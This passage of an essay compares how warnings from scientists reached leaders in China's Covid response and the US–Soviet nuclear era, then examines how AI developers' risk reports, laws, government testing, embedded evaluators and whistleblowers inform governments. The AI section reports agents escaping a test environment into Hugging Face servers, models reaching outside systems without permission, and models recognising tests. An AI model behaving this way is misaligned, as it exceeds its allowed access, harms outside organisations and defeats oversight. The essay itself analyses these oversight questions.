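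China's government gave up its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, after street protests and with outbreaks out of control. By the month before, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospital over the first five weeks. In *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. That estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from death notices at universities. But even a much lower figure would mean that China's worst losses came three years after the first warning, in a wave that its leaders had a long time to prepare for.

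Zero-Covid also slowed the repair of the reporting system. Xi called for reforms in February 2020, and the health commission published a draft law that October to protect people who report outbreaks. Yang notes that the legislature passed it only in April 2025. He thinks leaders were preoccupied with zero-Covid and their strategy depended on celebrating success, which made it hard to examine the mistakes in Wuhan.

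The new rules address the failures of 2020. Officials may now apply the strictest controls to a disease before anyone has identified it, hospitals must monitor unexplained illness, and since February 2026 the government has offered rewards to whoever first reports a major outbreak. Yang expects China to do better next time, but to improve least in the first uncertain days. Party committees still direct the response at every level, so doctors who report early will depend for protection on the hierarchy their reports may embarrass.

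## Nuclear scientists and the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union

Scientists' first warnings about nuclear weapons failed in both the United States and the Soviet Union, but later ones helped to bring about agreements between the two rivals, including a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. China and the United States, by contrast, each faced Covid-19 largely alone. Historians can follow many of the nuclear warnings on both sides because some Soviet archives opened in the 1990s.

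### Two papers that did not reach Truman

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chances of international control of the weapons. They expected Soviet scientists to catch up within a few years, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. James Franck took the report to Washington, but Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. There is no evidence that President Truman saw it.

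Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist on the project, had suggested a demonstration of the bomb to Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, at the end of May. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the group discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the shock would be lost. In mid-June Lawrence and three other physicists, who were better placed than Franck's group to advise the committee, concluded that no demonstration was likely to make Japan surrender, and the committee agreed.

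In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), the panel also wanted to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and to invite their ideas on cooperation. The committee reduced this to advice that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon when he met the allies in July. At that meeting, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The message lost content at each step, as in Tullock's "whispering down the lane". The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

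Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, had got a warning to a president in 1939, when he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein told Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. An economist who knew Roosevelt delivered it in person. In July 1945 Szilard had to go through the chain of command. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published his surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues also signed it. The petition went from Szilard to the physicist Arthur Compton, then to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer, and then to General Leslie Groves, the project's head. Groves disliked Szilard and was already looking for evidence against him (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). He held on to the petition until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and according to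 the Nuclear Museum neither Stimson nor Truman ever read it.

Wartime secrecy had made this part of a pluralist state work like a centralised one. Szilard's petition could reach the president by only one route, which went through a man who disliked Szilard, and nobody could legally go to a newspaper.

### How Eisenhower chose between experts

Scientists had more freedom to warn the public after the war. Eugene Rabinowitch, another of Franck's co-authors, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests, which the military could not withhold. More than 9,000 scientists had signed it.

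By then fallout had become a public issue. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), three times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive dust fell on some 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of its crew.

President Eisenhower was interested in a test ban, but much of what he heard from scientists came through Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed one. On 24 June 1957 Strauss brought Lawrence to the White House with Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the hydrogen bomb. They told Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout. He answered that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", but two days later he repeated their claim to reporters.

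That autumn the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In the alarm that followed, Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser, James Killian, and gave him a committee of scientists who did not answer to Strauss. In the spring of 1958 the committee advised that a test ban would, on balance, favour the United States. Eisenhower remarked that Teller and Lawrence had never completely convinced him. In August he offered to suspend testing, and from November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped for almost three years.

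Eisenhower couldn't check the physics himself, but another group of scientists gave him a second opinion, and he could see that Teller and Lawrence ran laboratories that designed bombs. He also already wanted an agreement, so the new advice suited him. Betts saw this as the drawback of competing agencies, since a leader can pick the advice he already prefers, and he can as easily pick advice against restraint as for it. In January 1950 Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against the advice of his main committee of atomic scientists, after Strauss, Teller and Lawrence had pressed for it.

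Teller's side also kept arguing after it had lost. In 1959 American physicists calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less, so a cheating country might be able to hide its tests. This strengthened the demand for inspections inside the Soviet Union, and the talks on a complete test ban stalled over this demand.

### The Soviet paper of 1954

Bravo worried Soviet scientists too. Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the Soviet bomb project since 1943, and three senior colleagues drafted an article warning that defence against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible and that exploding about a hundred of them could end life on Earth. They called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe the draft, which survives in the party's archive, in a bulletin of the Cold War International History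 Project (1994).

The hundred-bomb estimate was almost certainly too alarming. The nuclear powers went on to explode about 440 megatons in the atmosphere in all, equal to about 29 Bravo tests, and even at its peak the fallout added only about 5% to the average person's natural dose of radiation. The scientists had better grounds for saying that a nuclear war would devastate the countries fighting it.

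They presented the warning as a propaganda article, ostensibly a reply to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan for sharing nuclear material, which Moscow disliked. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the bomb project, had helped to write it and suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who were well known abroad and had nothing to do with the bomb.

Accounts of the episode often conflate the article with a speech by Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's successor as head of the government. Their order matters for judging whether one caused the other.

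| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 1954 | The United States explodes Bravo |
| 12 March | Malenkov says in an election speech that a war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation |
| 27 March | The United States explodes a second hydrogen bomb, which the draft article seems to mention |
| 1 April | Malyshev sends the draft to the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with copies to Malenkov and to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov |
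| April | Khrushchev and Molotov attack Malenkov at a Central Committee meeting |
| 27 April | *Izvestia* prints Malenkov's retraction |
| 31 January 1955 | The Central Committee condemns the speech and votes to remove Malenkov as premier |

Malenkov gave the speech almost three weeks before the draft reached Khrushchev. Smirnov and Zubok think that Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably already told him the substance of the draft. That is possible, but the day before the speech the world had learned about the evacuations that followed Bravo, and that news alone may have prompted him. TIME's *The Cold War* noted that his message was news to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that another war would destroy only capitalism.

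Malenkov retracted his warning by declaring that the Soviet Union would crush any attacker with the same weapons and that capitalism would collapse. The leadership never published the physicists' article, presumably because Khrushchev, Molotov or both vetoed it. Molotov did use the part that suited him, putting the physicists' objections to "Atoms for Peace" into the formal Soviet rejection of the plan.

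In the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Khrushchev complained that foreign communists had taken Malenkov's remark for party policy. Molotov asked the same meeting why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and said it "would be better to supply everyone with coffins now". The resolution in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) adds that such talk would discourage people from resisting the imperialists. But it also criticises Malenkov for the state of Soviet farming, his friendship with the executed secret police chief Lavrenti Beria and his softness over Germany. The speech was one of several charges brought by rivals who wanted him out.

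Khrushchev probably agreed with much of what he condemned. He later recalled that he couldn't sleep for days after learning the facts about nuclear weapons in 1953, and slept again only once he had concluded that nobody could ever use them (quoted in David Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994). In July 1955 the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, told Eisenhower that he favoured abolishing hydrogen bombs. The next year the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable.

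The two failures are the opposite of what the models of hierarchy would suggest. The American warnings of 1945 did not reach the president, while the Soviet warning reached three of the country's leaders within days. Szilard's petition had to pass through four people, one of them hostile, and Kurchatov's paper through one minister, who agreed with it. Kurchatov's paper failed at the top because the leaders were in a power struggle, and any leader who publicly said he believed it gave his rivals a way to attack him.

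### Sakharov and Khrushchev

Kurchatov did not give up, and early in 1957 he asked Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, to write about radiation from the "clean" bombs that American officials were advertising. In his *Memoirs* (1990) Sakharov recalled estimating that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would harm about 10,000 people over several thousand years. By that estimate, Bravo alone would harm 150,000. The calculation assumes that even tiny doses do proportionate harm, which scientists still dispute. In 1958 Khrushchev personally approved Sakharov's popular articles on the subject for foreign readers. The articles were useful to him because he had announced a halt to Soviet tests that March and the Americans were still testing.

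Khrushchev was less receptive when the advice went against his plans. He resumed testing in the autumn of 1958, although Kurchatov had flown to the Crimea to dissuade him. On 10 July 1961 he told a meeting of weapons scientists that he would end the testing pause that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had kept since late 1958. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would endanger the test ban talks, disarmament and world peace. Khrushchev then rebuked him in front of the others for meddling in politics.

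Sakharov went back to work and helped to design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, the largest ever. His colleagues Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov remember him accepting the job hoping to show politicians how inhuman such weapons were. Sakharov himself said he accepted it only after Khrushchev had turned him down.

Sakharov's note bypassed the whole hierarchy and reached Khrushchev in minutes. Khrushchev understood it, but he was in a confrontation over Berlin and wanted a show of strength.

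In 1962 Adamsky reminded Sakharov of an earlier American idea, a ban on tests everywhere except underground. Sakharov took it to Efim Slavsky, by then the minister in charge of the bomb project, who promised to pass it on and later told him that top leaders were interested. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted such a ban, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August. Sakharov was proud of his part, but Eisenhower had proposed a version of the ban in 1959 and Kennedy another in 1961, so the idea was hardly new to Khrushchev.

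Some good explanations of the treaty hardly mention scientists' warnings. One is that it needed no inspectors. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports that in July 1962 the departing American ambassador thought Khrushchev would allow at most one or two inspections a year, "and probably none", because he was convinced that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. A year later, in the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, the American negotiator Averell Harriman proposes setting that disagreement aside and banning tests in the air, space and the sea, but not underground. The other explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. Even Smirnov and Zubok, who give Kurchatov a critical role in enlightening Soviet leaders, say that only this crisis sobered both sides.

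Sakharov's appeal to Khrushchev failed in 1961, when the danger from fallout already existed. By 1963, the leaders of both countries had been badly frightened, and they had a proposal that could be verified and required them to give up little. The scientists' warnings help to explain why the two governments chose to make an agreement about testing, but do little to explain its timing.

### The case against missile defence

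In the 1960s, American scientists had to persuade people of a harder argument, that a country makes nuclear war more likely by defending itself against missiles. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 600 of the victim's. The victim can still fire 400 back, which is enough to deter an attack. If each side then builds a defence that can shoot down 500 missiles, half of a full attack of 1,000 would still get through, but none of the 400 missiles left after a surprise attack would. Each side would therefore gain by firing first in a crisis, and would know that the other would too. To be sure of landing 400 missiles after a surprise attack, each side would now need 2,250, so the defences would also speed up the arms race.

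Many Soviet officials found the idea of banning missile defence perverse. In his memoir *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) recalls an older man asking him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence.

The argument reached Moscow partly through the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs had been meeting since 1957. Soviet delegates needed the party's permission to go. *The Paradox of State Strength* (1995), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, cites a 1960 letter in which the Academy of Sciences asked the Central Committee to let it send a delegation. The Soviet government hoped to use the meetings for propaganda and watched its delegates closely.

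Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, checks Evangelista's account step by step. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case. Later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic to it, and two of the Americans who met him attributed the change to those conversations. According to von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, two eminent Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped to persuade their government. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash)* (1994), Joseph Rotblat, who helped to found Pugwash, calls Millionshchikov "a very powerful figure" in Russia.

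In March 1966, according to Timerbaev, Moscow told its ambassador in Washington to sound out the Americans about limiting missile defences together with offensive missiles, though in public it went on defending missile defences. The leaders of the two countries first discussed the matter face to face in June 1967 at Glassboro, New Jersey, which the Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes as the first time that the United States put the case for limits to Soviet leaders. Over lunch, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the danger to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes as "bemused". Given the private approach 15 months earlier, Kosygin's public resistance at Glassboro is a poor guide to what Moscow was prepared to discuss.

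Scientists continued the discussion at a Pugwash conference in 1967, where a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement caught the Soviet leadership's attention. In December Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. A record of one of the group's meetings in the National Security Archive lists Millionshchikov, Artsimovich and A. P. Vinogradov, one of Kurchatov's co-authors in 1954. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who later negotiated with Moscow for President Nixon. Other Soviet participants sat at the back and said nothing. Evangelista thinks that a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported directly to the Soviet leaders, in which case surveillance helped the argument reach them.

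Formal talks began in November 1969, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had delayed them by more than a year. The former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021) recounts that in May 1971 the two sides agreed to concentrate on a permanent treaty on missile defence, along with some limits on offensive weapons. They signed the treaty in May 1972. It allowed each side to defend two sites, and from 1974 only one.

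Rani finds strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists changed the minds of their leaders. Almost no record survives of what the scientists told Brezhnev or Kosygin. The leaders may simply have concluded that missile defence didn't work, which would have made it easy to give up in return for better relations with Washington. Rani thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's view that the scientists were decisive. The leaders may also have feared that the Americans would build a better system. Verification was again easy, because missile defences need enormous radars that satellites can photograph.

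The treaty did little to slow the arms race, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. It mattered more as the two countries' first major bilateral limit on nuclear weapons, and it gave later negotiators a shared way of talking about deterrence. Much of that language came from American specialists. The political scientist Emanuel Adler points out in *The emergence of cooperation* that leaders had no experience of nuclear war, so the specialists' theories shaped what they expected one to be like.

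### Is access worth more in a centralised state?

Evangelista explains this as a paradox. In a centralised state, few people can reach the leadership with a new idea, but if the leadership accepts it, nobody else has the power to block it. In a pluralist state, almost anyone can make a case, but so can their opponents. *The Paradox of State Strength* tests this explanation on Soviet and Russian policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. After 1989, scientists who favoured disarmament could campaign more freely but had less success in getting their policies adopted. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows the same networks from Khrushchev's time into the 1990s.

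The American debate on missile defence fits his description. When the Senate considered Nixon's proposed system in 1969, distinguished scientists testified on both sides, and the system survived by a very narrow margin.

His best Soviet example may be weaker than it looks. In February 1987 Sakharov, recently back from seven years of internal exile, argued in Moscow that Gorbachev should stop making nuclear cuts conditional on limits to Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence, because the system would never work well enough to matter. The leadership adopted this position within two weeks, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. But the American campaigner Jeremy Stone had told a Moscow audience much the same thing in April 1985, as quoted in slides from a talk by Evangelista (2023) in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. Soviet leaders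 took nearly two years to act on the idea, and by then they badly wanted a deal. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) attribute the Soviet retreat from the Cold War mainly to economic decline, which gave Gorbachev a strong reason to cut military spending whatever the scientists said.

The Soviet leadership also decided which scientists to listen to. In July 1967, less than a month after Glassboro, Sakharov wrote privately to the party leadership, urging it to accept the American offer on missile defence and asking to publish an article about it. The party refused. He let an essay covering the same subject circulate, and after it appeared abroad in July 1968, the authorities removed him from secret work. Millionshchikov was making a similar case at the time with official approval.

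Physicists had unusual standing because the state needed them for the bomb. Holloway reports an account in which Stalin called off an ideological purge of Soviet physics in 1949 for that reason. Other experts, such as the doctors in Wuhan, had no such protection. Even Dollezhal, who had designed reactors for the bomb project, could not get a hearing in 1979 for his warning about where to build power stations.

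Experts' easy influence over a leader is also a danger when the leader listens to the wrong one. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko won Stalin's backing for his false theories of heredity, and Soviet genetics took decades to recover. American biologists could have opposed someone like Lysenko in the universities, the press and Congress.

In a 1972 draft report to the Academy of Sciences, which Evangelista found in its archive, Millionshchikov credited the Pugwash meetings with proposals behind six treaties, including the test ban and the missile defence treaty. He ran the Soviet side of Pugwash, so he had a strong reason to show results. More detached scholars are cautious. Kraft (2018) writes that historians still know "remarkably little" about the impact of groups like Pugwash.

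Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience transfers easily to China. Soviet and American scientists seldom met, which made Pugwash special, whereas Chinese and American scientists meet often. The Soviet economy was falling behind from the 1970s, so restraint saved money that Moscow needed, while China's has been catching up with America's. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow scientific advice that the rest of the security establishment opposed.

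## What AI developers know and what governments are told

In the historical cases, the state usually owned the dangerous thing or employed the people who understood it. Szilard and Kurchatov worked on government bomb projects, and Wuhan's doctors worked in public hospitals. Thiokol was a private company, but NASA bought its boosters and could read the test results. By contrast, private companies build and own the most advanced AI models, keep the records of how those models behaved, and employ most of the people who can interpret the records. A government knows only what a company publishes, what the law makes it report, what official testers find, what outside evaluators are allowed to reveal, and what employees disclose on their own initiative.

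The companies also know sooner, because they use new models internally before releasing them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise in that period.

### What companies publish about themselves

In October 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a trial version of a new kind of report, along with a review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe. Further risk reports followed in February and August 2026.

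A risk report is a company's argument that its product is safe enough, so outside reviews matter more than the company's conclusions. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But METR's reviewers based that view partly on their own tests, and would probably have disagreed if they had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR found too small and too crudely worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

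One part of the August report covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public one made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

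Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut parts of it but did neither. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's own report, so they could notice omissions from the public version but not from the internal one.

Another part of the report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, their abilities could grow faster than people can check them, so the company's safety policy sets an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one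 of the private indicators.

The public sentence was defensible, but it told readers only which side of the threshold the company thought it was on. It was about as informative as Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, who can say "below 70" but not "69". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Five days later the company declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

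Outsiders know about these differences only because Anthropic showed METR both versions. They can't compare versions from a company that shows evaluators less, and such a company may well leave out more.

### What the law makes them report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest of these companies must publish and follow a safety plan, and assess the catastrophic risks of each new model in a public report. They may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must describe the removals in general terms and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. This is one of the few rules anywhere that applies to a model before its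 release.

A company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

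The year's best-known incident fits this definition poorly. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that a group of its AI agents had left a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Nobody was physically injured, so California's right to a report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and on who decides how much extra risk is "material".

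The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a company has grounds to argue that it need not report what happens in its own tests.

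Every such deadline starts when the company notices the incident, which can take months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had reached outside systems without permission. It found three and disclosed them in July. The search had missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth case, from January, while collecting files that METR, an outside organisation, had requested. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months at a company better equipped than most to find it.

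A company can also play down an incident after reporting it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for a letter telling Congress that the cases were best understood as the result of a set-up mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that it "could have been handled better". The set-up mistake was real, so the letter was not false, but it gave legislators the cause that was easiest to fix, much as Soviet officials had blamed the Leningrad accident on a faulty tube. Anthropic did, however, publish its own longer account within weeks.

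### Testing by governments

Governments that test models themselves depend less on how companies describe them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many leading models, usually by agreement with the developer, because no British law requires companies to hand them over. The EU's AI Office has had the legal right to demand access to models for its own evaluations since August 2026.

On 4 August the British institute published an account of its tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this. The institute published its account even though it was running the tests and had reason to be embarrassed, and it has since changed how it sets them up. Anthropic had to examine its model's behaviour in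 response. A state that finds such behaviour itself does not have to wait for a company to decide whether it meets a legal definition.

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing only the finished model shortly before release isn't enough. The company may have been using the model internally for some time. Much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot see by questioning the model. Models can also recognise a test and behave accordingly, so a clean result may mean little.

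### Evaluators inside the building

These objections led evaluators to ask for the same kind of access employees have. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published but could not edit its findings, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and gave evaluators desks.

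Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The company supplied equipment and workspace for six people and kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged the same level of access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the view that the terms OpenAI signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire did not meet that pledge. Apollo Research published its terms in detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

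| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Company's control over publication | Can require some redactions, cannot veto | Can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |
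| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | How redactions affect their conclusions | Whether restrictions affected their conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Some of the smaller terms matter as much as the redactions. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may come in. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. The engineers' objections to the Challenger launch would have been this kind of employee information.

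The first large report based on inside access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

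A combined index of test scores gave an estimated factor of 1.9, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, a detailed account of how one company did it would help its rivals do the same. Anthropic also cites the need to withhold information that could help malicious users and to protect commercial secrets about computing and training. Protecting commercial secrets is a more self-interested reason, but an ordinary one. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss,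 so readers at least know what kinds are missing.

These reasons not to publish the evidence don't justify withholding it from officials who can keep it confidential. Nuclear and aviation regulators routinely read confidential company files. Under Transluce's agreement, the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms mention no government. An official who reads METR's public report therefore has to take its conclusion largely on trust. That may be enough for an official who already trusts METR, but anyone who wants to resist the conclusion can point out that the evidence is missing and that even METR's staff thought much of it was open to several interpretations.

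Trust in evaluators also depends on their independence, and they rely on AI companies less for money than for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI beyond computing costs and workspace, but each still needs the company to invite it back. The Chinese air monitors gradually began to collude after local officials formed ties with them. An evaluator who hopes for a longer stay next year has a similar but weaker incentive, though METR has so far shown little sign of acting on it.

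### Staff who speak out

Employees can give a government information that no agreement covers, at some risk to themselves. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News reported that on 9 October OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not publicly described what it says they shared.

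The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

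Both accounts could be partly true. A company can tell staff to help an evaluator and still limit what they hand over, and a researcher might cross that limit because the evaluator could not otherwise understand the incident. Without seeing the material, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it as a pretext. The effect on colleagues depends less on who is right, because they have seen three people lose their jobs in a dispute over what to tell an outsider. The researchers fear that OpenAI's communication about it has already discouraged open disagreement.

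SB 53 would probably have been little help to the three. It forbids retaliation against employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they have good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or break the law. But it protects only disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, so it does not cover disclosures to METR. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

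California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of law to a public agency, but building a dangerous AI system may not be illegal. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but a European court would be unlikely to protect their job.

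### China

Chinese developers publish less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American ones, and some of what they publish comes from state-backed institutes. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks including biological misuse, cyberattacks and deception, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". Commercial companies mostly tested whether their models refused harmful requests, as Moonshot, a Beijing company, did in its 2025 technical report on its Kimi K2 model. Such tests show little about how much help a model could give if someone got past its refusals. No Chinese company had published anything like Anthropic's risk reports by the end of 2025.

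Chinese regulators nevertheless see more than American ones in some respects. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying standard lists 31 risks, mostly about content, such as inciting subversion, discrimination and breaches of copyright. Regulators therefore learn in some detail whether a chatbot will criticise the party, but much less about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The rules exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so China's oversight also has a gap before release. A government-backed safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies need not follow it.

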